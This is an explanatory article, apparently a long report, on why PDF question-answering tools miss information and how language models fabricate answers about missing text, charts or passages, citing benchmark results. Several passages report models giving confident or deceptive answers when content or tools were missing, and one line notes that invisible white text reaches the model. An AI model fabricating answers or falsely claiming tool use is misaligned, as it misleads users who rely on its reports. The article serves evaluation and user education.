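Take a collection of $n$ texts, and suppose that for every possible set of $k$ texts there is a question that should return exactly that set. Treat each embedding as an arrow of length 1, and require every right text to beat every wrong one by a score of at least $2\gamma$. Now compare two questions whose right answers are different sets, $S$ and $T$. Some text $i$ is in $S$ but not $T$, and some text $j$ is in $T$ but not $S$. The question for $S$ must score $i$ above $j$, and the question for $T$ must score $j$ above $i$. Adding the two requirements gives

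$$(q_S-q_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$$

where the $q$'s are the questions' arrows and the $v$'s are the texts'. The tips of two arrows of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so $q_S$ and $q_T$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart.

The rest of the proof is about packing balls. Draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around the tip of each question's arrow. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius $1+\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ small ones. There is one small ball for each set of $k$ texts, and therefore

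$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of such sets, which grows quickly as $n$ and $k$ increase. With a million texts, sets of 1,000 and $\gamma=0.1$, an embedding needs at least 3,296 numbers. The argument depends on the margin. If the differences between scores could be arbitrarily small and computers had unlimited precision, roughly $2k$ numbers would be enough for a collection of any size.

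For one PDF, the limit hardly matters. The 60-page report discussed earlier gives pdfGPT 160 passages, from which it can choose five in about 820 million ways. With $\gamma=0.1$, the formula requires at least 9 numbers per embedding, and pdfGPT's embeddings have 512. The formula understates what a search needs. When Weller and colleagues had a computer adjust the embeddings directly to fit the right answers, without using any language, 160 texts needed about 24 numbers per embedding even for sets of two, which is still far below 512.

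Their practical test, LIMIT, is more worrying for PDF tools. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and the things they like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two right answers, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people. No embedding model tested found even 20% of the right descriptions in its top 100 results, while BM25 found 94%.

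A smaller version has just the 46 texts, so it is closer in size to a PDF. The best embedding model, Promptriever, put 54% of the right texts in its top two and 90% in its top ten. Google's Gemini Embedding put 34% in its top two and 72% in its top ten. BM25 put 98% in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, received all 46 texts and 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly.

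The mathematical limit can't explain these failures, because embeddings of 12 numbers are enough for 46 texts and Promptriever's have 4,096. Weller and colleagues suspect other weaknesses in the models. Training on similar questions barely helped, so unfamiliarity isn't the main cause. Each text lists many unrelated things, only one of which matters to the question, and a single embedding has to cover them all. An equipment inventory or a fee schedule in a PDF is similar in form, so embedding search may well have trouble there too.

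BM25 did well partly because the questions named the items exactly as the texts did. When the researchers replaced the items in the texts with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, putting it behind most of the embedding models. The score of Qwen3 Embedding, one of those models, fell by 39%.

### The right passage among similar ones

A language model can also receive the right passage but answer from a different one. Seekr, an AI company, tested this with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements (Sugue, November 2026, *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*). Given only the correct statement, Llama-3.3-70B answered 95% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 92.5%. When Seekr added similar statements from other years, accuracy fell to 85% for Llama and 87.5% for Qwen.

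The drop is eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. This is one company's study, and both models date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current tools. The error is easy to understand, since statements from two years can have the same headings and layout but different numbers. Failed searches lowered accuracy much more. When the models had to rely on a search through all the statements, only 37% and 30% of their answers were right.

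The same confusion can arise within one PDF. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinRank*, a set of test questions on company filings, that similar facts recur in different sections of a filing and for different years. The model can even give the right number based on the wrong passage. Sending it more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but also adds more that look similar.

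Newer models make a related mistake by using a real figure that measures something other than what was asked. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested eight models on vaguely worded financial questions. When the figure was not the quantity asked for, seven models answered wrongly 69–90% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 30% of the time. A user who looks up such a figure will find it in the document, and has to read the row label and column heading to notice the error.

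## ChatGPT: what the model receives from a long PDF

pdfGPT sends the model five passages, however long the document is. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, restricts the model much less. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a help page for the version sold to large organizations, explains that a document under 110,000 tokens goes into the context window whole. At 800 tokens to a page, that is about 137 pages, so the tenant's 40-page lease would fit three times over. If a document is longer, the model receives its first 110,000 tokens and can reach the rest only through a hybrid search.

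These details date from June 2026, and OpenAI warned that they could change without notice. In November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, an index of help articles, still listed the page but with a reworded summary, so the text may have changed too. Part of the page was already out of date in June. It listed a maximum window of 128,000 tokens for ChatGPT Enterprise's models, while OpenAI listed 196,000 for GPT-5.5 Thinking elsewhere. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026) reports that by September, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had 256,000 tokens on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI may well have raised the 110,000 limit for them.

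On cheaper plans the limit must often be lower. For models that answer without reasoning first, AI Toolbox lists windows of 27,000 tokens on the Free plan and 54,000 on Plus. The answer has to fit in the window too. The lease has 32,000 tokens, so it would not fit in the Free plan's window.

### The front of the document and the rest

With a staff handbook of 300,000 tokens, or 375 pages, the model receives 110,000 tokens (37%) directly and the other 238 pages are available only through the search. If the notice period is on page 20, the model has that page for every question, but if it is on page 300, the answer depends on whether the search finds it.

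This matters because long documents often put exceptions and details at the back, such as the schedules of a contract or the notes to a company's accounts. Suppose page 20 of the handbook sets a notice period of two months, and an amendment on page 350 raises it to three months for managers. If the search misses the amendment, a manager may get the answer "two months" with a correct reference to page 20, and checking that page won't reveal the mistake.

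A user who knows about the limit can upload only the relevant chapter. For summaries, OpenAI similarly recommends breaking up documents of many hundreds of pages.

A second file can also push out part of the first. When several files together exceed 110,000 tokens, ChatGPT divides 55,000 tokens equally among them. It then shares out another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each file is left. Suppose the tenant uploads the lease together with a 200,000-token guide to housing law. Each file first gets 27,500 tokens, which leaves 4,500 tokens of the lease and 172,500 of the guide. In the second round, the lease gets

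$$55{,}000\times\frac{4{,}500}{4{,}500+172{,}500}\approx 1{,}400$$

The model therefore receives about 28,900 tokens of the lease and misses the other 3,100, or nearly four pages. If ChatGPT starts at the beginning of each file, as it does with a single document, the missing pages are the last ones, where a lease's special conditions may well be. The model would have received the whole lease if the tenant had uploaded it alone.

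### Twenty passages out of 499

OpenAI's help page doesn't include the number of passages ChatGPT's search returns, but OpenAI publishes the settings of a similar search tool for developers. By default, that tool splits a document into 800-token passages, each overlapping the next by 400 tokens, and gives the model at most 20 of them (OpenAI, *Assistants File Search*). OpenAI scheduled the API described in that guide to close in August 2026, but *Retrieval*, its guide to the search outside that API, has the same passage length and overlap.

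With these settings, each passage starts 400 tokens after the one before. A PDF of 200,000 tokens, or 250 pages, therefore makes

$$1+\frac{200{,}000-800}{400}=499$$

passages. Twenty of them come to 16,000 tokens, so one use of the tool supplies at most 8% of the document. It can supply much less, because neighbouring passages repeat half of each other's text. If the best 20 passages followed one another in a single chapter, they would contain only 8,400 different tokens, or 4.2% of the PDF.

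Because the passages overlap, a clause and the exception right after it always appear together in at least one passage if they total 400 tokens or fewer.

Developers can change the number of passages. When they run the search directly, it returns 10 passages (4% of the same PDF) by default and at most 50 (20%). They can also set a minimum relevance score, but the default is zero, so the tool passes on weak matches much as pdfGPT does. OpenAI warns that weak matches can make answers worse.

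### Questions that need one passage and questions that need them all

A question like "What is the notice period?" can still be answered when the model receives at most 8% of the PDF. A single clause usually holds the answer, and it probably contains the word "notice". Because the passages overlap, the clause will often appear in two of them, and the search only has to rank one of the two among the top 20 of 499.

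Asking ChatGPT to "list every exception" has the same problem as asking pdfGPT for all twelve recommendations. If the PDF has 30 exceptions, each several pages from the next, 20 passages leave out at least ten of them even if the search works perfectly. If the search returns two overlapping passages for each exception it finds, the model receives only ten of the 30.

Shorter lists are risky too. If the search has a 90% chance of finding each exception, and the chances are independent, it finds all ten exceptions only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$). The user may not notice that one is missing, because a list of nine looks as complete as a list of ten.

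Questions about what a document leaves out have a similar problem. A single passage can show that a contract mentions subletting, but the model needs the whole contract to establish that it doesn't. If none of the 20 passages mentions subletting, the model can properly conclude only that the search didn't find it.

OpenAI's advice to Enterprise users is consistent with this. OpenAI recommends the search for specific questions, such as what the company's early retirement policy is, and warns that ChatGPT can struggle to summarize very large documents or compare several large files. Someone who needs the staff policies for every state should ask about each state separately.

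### Searching more than once

Several searches can cover more of the document than a single search. According to the June help page, OpenAI's GPT models ran one search per question in ChatGPT Enterprise, while its o-series reasoning models could run several, typically two or three. OpenAI recommended the o-series for questions with several parts, such as one about early retirement, parental leave and overseas transfers.

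The o-series models ran their searches one after another, so they could use the results of the first search to word the second. Suppose clause 14 of a contract allows early termination after a "relevant event", and Schedule 3 defines that term. A model has no reason to search for the definition until it has received clause 14. The developers' tool also splits complex questions into several searches, but it can run them in parallel. Searches for "termination" and "notice" that start at the same time may both miss Schedule 3.

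If a model ran three searches and each returned 20 different passages, it would receive up to 24% of the 200,000-token PDF. That would help with the list of exceptions but wouldn't show when the list was complete, because a search that finds nothing new may have used the wrong words. OpenAI warned that even the o-series might struggle with questions that need more than three searches. Its page has no test results showing how much the extra searches help.

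In the current version of the developers' tool, the model determines whether to run a search. OpenAI demonstrates this with GPT-6 Astra in its guide to file search. Without a search, the model can use only the prompt and what it learned in training. With a search, the answer includes citations, but those in OpenAI's example give only the file name, which doesn't help someone who uploaded a single PDF find the page.

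### Sending the whole document or searching it

A developer using GPT-6 Astra could send it the whole 200,000-token PDF. At the model's basic price, that costs $2 per question, while sending 20 passages costs 16 cents.

Sending the whole document has the clearest advantage for questions like "List every exception", because the model receives all the exceptions, even those whose wording doesn't resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored perfectly when given all 46 short texts in the small version of LIMIT. But a 250-page PDF is much longer, and tests of thirty-five models found that models fabricate more often as documents get longer.

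Searching helps most when a question has one answer and the document contains many similar passages. In Seekr's study, similar financial statements lowered Llama's accuracy from 95% to 85%. A perfect search would leave those statements out.

These figures give a rough idea of how good the search has to be. Let $r$ be the chance that it finds the right text, and assume that the model never answers correctly without it. If the search returns nothing misleading, it beats sending everything when

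$$0.95\,r>0.85$$

or when $r$ is above about 0.89. In the test by Kobeissi and Langlais, embedding search found 60% of the answer pages even when it searched only the right company filing. The two studies used different documents, and Seekr's collection of similar statements was not one long PDF, so the threshold of 0.89 is only illustrative. Still, a search has to be very reliable before leaving text out makes the answers more accurate.

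A clean comparison would give the same model the same extracted text, once in full and once as passages selected by a search. Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *FATHOMS-RAG*. They asked six open models, which anyone can download and run, 93 questions about eight AI research papers. In one set-up, an embedding search gave the model three passages of about 1,000 characters each. In the other, the model received up to 15,000 characters of text from the relevant papers.

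On questions about ordinary text, all six models did better with the longer extract, and their average score rose from 0.55 to 0.63. The longer extract may explain only part of the gain, because the second set-up also used a different program to extract the text and used information attached to each question to pick the right papers. 15,000 characters is only about five pages, so the experiment didn't test how well a model handles hundreds of pages.

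### Tables and figures

Both approaches lose information during text extraction. The FATHOMS-RAG questions show how much this matters, because many of them require information from a table or figure.

The set-up with the embedding search ignored tables and images. The other set-up ran character recognition on every page and tried to rebuild the tables. Hildebrand and colleagues also tested commercial models that can process images directly. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in both set-ups and for Claude Sonnet 4, the commercial model with the highest overall score. Each pair of numbers gives the score for correct answers, then the hallucination rate.

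| Where the answer is | Llama, text-only search | Llama, character recognition | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.62 / 0.26 | 0.78 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.06 |
| Tables | 0.15 / 0.38 | 0.08 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.08 |
| Images | 0.21 / 0.64 | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.82 / 0.21 |
| A mix of these in one paper | 0.34 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| A mix of these in several papers | 0.29 / 0.80 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.62 / 0.50 |

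The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was phrased as a statement of fact and lacked any of the expected phrases, so an incomplete answer counted as one even if everything in it was true. Their automatic check also misclassified some replies that began with words like "the provided excerpt does not contain" as statements of fact. The true rate of made-up answers is probably lower than these figures, especially for the text-only search, where a reviewer found two such mistakes in a small sample.

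Judging by the published rates, the test seems to have included only 13 questions about tables and 14 about images, so Llama's score of 0.15 on tables corresponds to two correct answers. Llama hallucinated on nine of the 14 image questions with the text-only search, but on only two with character recognition, which can read the labels in a diagram.

When the answer is in a figure, a text-only search may still return related text. For example, the sentence "Figure 4 shows how accuracy falls as noise increases" closely matches a question about accuracy at a certain noise level. The model then receives the topic and the trend without the number, which makes it easy to invent a plausible one.

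Character recognition didn't help Llama with tables, and none of the other open models got more than about three of the 13 table questions right in either set-up. The 15,000-character limit may partly explain this, since research papers often put their main results after the first five pages. Claude Sonnet 4 got 12 of the 13 right. That gap is too large to be chance, but it may be due to the difference in models rather than the limit. The papers were also freely available online, so Claude may have remembered them from training, and the researchers note that commercial systems may have used web search.

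### How ChatGPT handles images and scans

ChatGPT used to ignore images inside PDFs. In June 2026, only Enterprise customers could ask about them, according to OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ*. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, updated in November, no longer includes that restriction and states that ChatGPT can analyze charts and diagrams in PDFs.

This still depends on where the user puts the file. If someone attaches a PDF directly to a chat, ChatGPT can process both its text and its images. It may leave out the images if the user saves the PDF in a project, which groups related chats and files, or if the maker of a GPT (a custom version of ChatGPT) adds it as background knowledge. A question about a chart in the same PDF can therefore get a proper answer in one place and a guess in another. OpenAI recommends attaching the PDF to the chat or uploading the chart as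 a separate image.

Scanned documents are the extreme case, because every page is an image. Some scans also have a layer of text from earlier character recognition, which a text-only tool can use. Users can check for this layer by trying to select a sentence in a PDF reader. If they can select nothing, or only the whole page, the page probably has no text to extract. The text layer may also contain mistakes. If character recognition misread "3 months" as "8 months", the search and the model get the wrong number, while the user sees the right one on the page.

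Text that is invisible to the reader, such as white letters on a white background, can still reach the model.

### Answers about images the model never received

A model asked about a missing image should say that it can't see it. OpenAI tested this by deleting all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. In its GPT-5 announcement in August 2025, OpenAI reported that o3, its earlier reasoning model, still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

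The improvement came at least partly from training. According to GPT-5's system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI removed important content from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. It also trained the model with tools that were broken or switched off. In a test with a broken web-browsing tool, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-5. A model is in much the same position when a file search fails.

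Both tests closely resemble the training, which may explain the large gains. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 declined 53% of the time when it should have, and o3 44%.

The gain on missing images didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as more likely than earlier models to make up answers about missing images. OpenAI found that this was partly due to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model can't follow that rule and also report that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the rule.

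GPT-5.2 did much better in ordinary use, where an automatic monitor classed 1.6% of its responses as deceptive, a slightly lower rate than GPT-5's. That category covers many kinds of behaviour, including made-up facts and false claims about using a tool. Missing files are probably rare in everyday conversations, so the overall rate could be low even if GPT-5.2 is often deceptive when a file is missing.

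OpenAI took a similar approach in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), estimating deception by having the new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations. In a separate health test in that report, GPT-5.4 sought further context much less often than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information might have been missing.

A PDF tool that drops images can create a harder version of the CharXiv test, because the model still receives the text around the missing image. Suppose a water report has a chart captioned "Burst pipes per year, 2015–2020", and a user asks for the 2019 number and "just the number". The caption shows that the number exists, but the model doesn't receive the chart, and the user's wording doesn't allow it to explain that. If the user asks for "the number, or 'not visible'", the model can give a short, true answer. OpenAI's sample prompt for answers that users can audit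 includes a similar option, "No information found."

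## Thirty-five models asked about things the documents do not contain

OpenAI tested what a model does when an image is missing by deleting the charts from a set of questions. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a similar test with text on a far larger scale. Roig gave 35 open models collections of business documents and included questions that the documents don't answer. A specific answer to one of these questions is a fabrication, and the right response is abstention, such as replying "Unknown".

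The collections were 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens long, or 40, 160 and 250 pages at 800 tokens to a page. The shortest is as long as the tenant's lease. Roig tested all 35 models at 40 pages, 26 at 160 and 11 at 250, because many models can't process the longer texts. He ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. Altogether the models processed 172 billion tokens.

### Documents written from a database

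A test like this needs questions whose answers are certainly absent from the documents. With real documents, someone would have to read every page to be sure, and a model might still know the answer from its training. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) avoids both problems with a method called RIKER, which starts from invented facts.

A program fills a database with made-up people, companies, dates and sums of money. It then generates documents from the database without using a language model, filling in templates that vary the wording and the order of the sections. The documents are leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear in all three, so an agent who arranged a lease may also be the subject of an evaluation.

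Some questions need only one document, such as what the monthly rent is in a particular lease. Others need several, such as how many leases a landlord has. Some unanswerable questions are about a person or company that appears nowhere in the collection. The program takes the name from the unused part of its list, so it looks just like the names that do appear. Others are about a detail missing from one of the documents, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets.

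Since the database contains every fact in the collection, a program can grade the replies without a human or a second language model. If a model states the rent of a tenant who doesn't exist, it must have made up the number or taken it from someone else's lease. The question about the pet deposit is closer to what a PDF user would ask. Roig gives a single fabrication rate for both kinds of question, so it isn't clear which was harder.

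The questions come with rules about the form of the reply, such as "Reply with only the number", which may push the rates up. GPT-5.2 made up more answers about missing images under similar rules.

### Fabrication rates from 1% to 78%

At 40 pages, the best model was GLM 4.5, a Chinese open model, which made up answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions. One other model stayed below 5%, and five more were between 5% and about 7%. The median rate was about 25%, and the worst model, the small Granite 4.0 H Tiny, reached 78%. These are best cases, because Roig took each model's lowest rate at any temperature.

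Most of the published rates for 40 pages are multiples of 1/1,008, which suggests Roig asked 126 unanswerable questions eight times each. If so, GLM 4.5 gave 12 fabricated answers in 1,008 attempts. Those 12 answers may have come from two or three questions that it got wrong in most runs, so its exact rate is uncertain.

Too few questions can distort the results. In Roig's 2025 study, the 40-page test had 110 questions, only about 11 of which were unanswerable. Qwen3 Next 80B had a fabrication rate of 41% in that test, compared with 7% in the larger one. Roig suspected at the time that the small number of questions had caused the high rate.

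### Longer documents

The table gives the lowest fabrication rate at any temperature for seven of the models.

| Model | 40 pages | 160 pages | 250 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
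| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | – |

The rate of made-up answers rose between 40 and 160 pages for 19 of 26 models, though often only slightly. Among the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the median rate was 23% at 40 pages, 22% at 160 and 41% at 250. GLM 4.6 was one of the best models at 40 pages and the worst of the 11 at 250.

Every model tested at 250 pages had a rate above 10%, partly because of which models were tested at that length. Of the five models that stayed below 10% at 160 pages, only Qwen3 Next was also tested at 250. GLM 4.5 can't process that much text.

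A longer collection contains more leases that resemble the one in the question, so a model has more plausible numbers to copy by mistake. This may explain part of the rise, but Roig didn't test it. A single 250-page report may give different results from hundreds of short documents with the same layout. Still, the results support the advice to upload only the relevant chapter, if the user knows which chapter that is.

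### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

A model that is good at finding facts in a document may be very bad at admitting that a fact isn't there. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, correctly answered 90% of the questions that needed only one document. GLM 4.5 Air, a smaller relative of GLM 4.5, got 91%. On the unanswerable questions, Llama made up an answer 53% of the time and GLM 4.5 Air 6%. (These rates are for the temperature at which each model had its best overall accuracy. Llama's lowest rate at any temperature was 49.5%.)

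Finding a fact is a different ability from abstaining, which requires a model to recognize that the best match for the question isn't good enough. A model that always answered from the best match could get every answerable question right, but it would give the security deposit when asked for a pet deposit that the lease doesn't mention.

A low fabrication rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model could achieve 0% by replying "Unknown" to every question. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, fell from 47% to 28% when the collection grew from 40 to 160 pages. But the model had found only 15% of the facts in the shorter collection, so it would be a poor choice for answering questions about a PDF.

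Model size doesn't explain the differences well. The best rates for Llama 3.1 at 40 pages were 40% with 8 billion weights, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. All the GLM models did better than any of these. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication depends mainly on training, which is plausible, although Roig didn't examine how the developers trained the models.

The difference between models matters even when the search is perfect. In the earlier example, the water report didn't answer 20 of the 100 questions. At the rates above, Llama 3.1 70B would make up answers to about 11 of those 20, and GLM 4.5 Air to one.

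### Temperature has no consistent effect

Developers often set the temperature to zero for factual work, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them. It gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42, and a higher temperature did in the other 48.

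Roig takes this to mean that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination for most models. But those 48 cases are split among three temperatures. If temperature made no difference, zero would have the lowest rate in about a quarter of the combinations, or 22 or 23. Zero did better than that, with the lowest rate in 42. The differences in fabrication between temperatures were often small anyway.

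Lowering the temperature makes the model's most likely reply more common, whether that reply is an abstention or a fabrication. In the earlier example, "Found Nothing" was the more likely reply, so a lower temperature reduced the share of invented answers. If the invented answer had been more likely, at 70% to 30%, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 would have raised its share to 94%.

A temperature of zero has a clearer drawback with long documents. A model can start to repeat itself and never finish, because there is no randomness to break the pattern. At 250 pages, this happened in 2.59% of GLM 4.7's replies at a temperature of zero and 0.05% at 1.0. At 160 pages, it happened in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at zero and 2% at 1.0. Users would at least notice this failure, unlike a well-worded fabrication.

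### The risk over several questions

Even a low rate adds up over a long session. If a model makes up an answer to each unanswerable question with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one fabrication in $n$ such questions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one question in five has no answer in the document, a reader who asks 20 questions would ask four that are unanswerable. The chance of getting at least one made-up answer to those four is about 5% for GLM 4.5, 22% for a model that makes up answers 6% of the time, 68% for one with a 25% rate, and 95% for Llama 3.1 70B, which has a 53% rate.

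The errors may not be independent. If all four questions concern the same missing schedule of a contract, a model may abstain on all four or make up all four answers. With a 6% rate, the chance of any fabrication would then be closer to 6% than 22%, but an unlucky reader would get four false answers that fit together, which could make them more convincing.

### What the study doesn't cover

Roig put the whole collection in the prompt and used no embedding search, so the rates apply most directly to tools that give the model the whole document, as ChatGPT does with shorter files. The documents were all in English and were cleaner than many real PDFs, with no scanning errors or contradictions between sources.

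The study also covers only open models available at the end of 2025, so it gives no rates for GPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's test with deleted charts allows only a rough comparison. GPT-5 gave confident answers to 9% of those questions, close to the 5–7% rate for most of the top open models on missing text.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems for business documents and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Automatic marking against a database leaves little room for bias in the scoring, but Roig chose the kinds of document and question.

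### Passages on the right subject without the answer

A tool that searches the document is likely to send the model passages on the right subject even when the answer is missing. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how models handle such passages.

They define a set of passages as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a tool can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. The passages must also settle any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

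*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two members of the team, gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the web error its name. A passage explaining that mistyped addresses cause 404 errors is relevant to the question but insufficient to answer it.

The researchers first had people label 115 question-passage pairs by whether the passage was sufficient to answer the question. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels. They then used it to sort 1,452 questions from three standard test sets in the same way, and had a language model grade the answers as right, wrong or abstaining. In one set, 55% of the questions came with insufficient passages.

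The results for the 115 pairs are the clearest because they don't depend on Gemini's labels. People judged the passages sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong, with sufficient passages | Wrong, with insufficient passages | Right, with insufficient passages | Abstained, with insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% |
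| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 9.6% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% |

The contrast is largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave two wrong answers when the passages were sufficient and 19 when they weren't. GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers hardly changed. The samples are small and the models date from 2024, so the percentages don't carry over to current models.

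The correct answers in the fourth column are also a problem for someone asking about a PDF, because the passages don't support them. If these answers count as hallucinations, Gemini 1.5 Pro hallucinated on half of the 52 questions and GPT-4o on 38%.

Joren and colleagues looked at how models arrive at such answers. Some questions have only two possible answers, so a guess is often right. In other cases the passages contain part of the answer and the model supplies the rest from its training. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passages list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the role has to come from the model's training. A reader who checked the passages would find the actress's name and might assume that they support the rest of the answer.

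### Why some evidence can be worse than none

Sending a model passages that lack the answer may do more harm than sending none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. But the first figure covers a whole test set, while the second covers only the questions whose passages were insufficient, so the comparison overstates the effect if those questions were harder.

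The researchers also found that models abstained less often once they received passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. Much of that fall is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. The fall is worrying where a model answered but still lacked the information it needed.

Joren and colleagues suggest that any passages at all may make a model more confident. Related passages also give it material for a wrong answer. The water report gives spending on leaks for 2018 and 2020, so a question about 2019 would bring up both figures, and the model could repeat one or calculate something in between. Without the passages, it would have no figure from the report, and "I don't know" would be a more natural reply.

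A minimum search score wouldn't filter these passages out, so the tool has to check whether they answer the question.

### Checking the passages before answering

Joren and colleagues propose a check that combines two signals. One is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The other is a label from a second, smaller model, FLAMe, which classifies the passages as sufficient or insufficient. A formula that they fit to earlier results turns the two into a probability that the answer is wrong:

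$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1c+b_2s)}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $s$ is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 if not, and the $b$'s are fitted weights. If the probability is above a chosen limit, the tool replaces the answer with an abstention. A hospital could set a strict limit and accept fewer answers, while someone looking for ideas could set a loose one.

Among the questions the tool still answered, adding the sufficiency label raised the share of right answers by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma, the gain was over 10% in places on one test set but zero on another, where the fitting gave the label no weight. FLAMe reads long passages in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole text sufficient if any piece is, so it can miss an answer that needs facts from two pieces.

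The researchers advise against abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient, because the tool would lose answers that the model gets right anyway. But a PDF tool meant to answer only from the document should withhold those answers. A strict rule would also make some mistakes, since Gemini 1.5 Pro mislabelled 8 of the 115 pairs, about four in each direction. At those error rates, with 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones, the rule would block about five good answers and let through one or two of the unanswerable questions, though the model might still abstain on those.

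Training a model to abstain was less successful. The team trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the passages were insufficient. On one test set, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. OpenAI had far better results when it trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content, so this failure may be due more to the small model and short training than to the idea of training models to abstain.

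A newer Google product searches again when a result is insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give the example of a doctor who asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergies. The first search finds the medicines and the diet. A checking step compares the passages and a draft answer with the question, and detects that the allergies are missing. The system then searches for words such as "rashes" and checks again before it answers.

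Google tested this with 824 questions on a collection of 2,676 PDFs. The system answered 90.1% correctly, even when it first had to pick the right collection out of four. The result is recent and comes from a leading closed model, but Google was testing its own product and a language model graded the answers. The test covers only questions that have answers, many of which need facts from several documents, so it doesn't show what the system does when a second and third search find nothing because the answer doesn't exist.

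### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many tests of document tools also don't measure how often a model fabricates. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air look equally good on the single-document questions, so a developer who tested only those would have no reason to prefer the model that fabricates less. Most general benchmarks even favour the model that guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper.

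Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, because its extra guesses were sometimes right and a wrong answer lowered the score no more than an abstention did.

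The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With this safeguard, every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard.

Their remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

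$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

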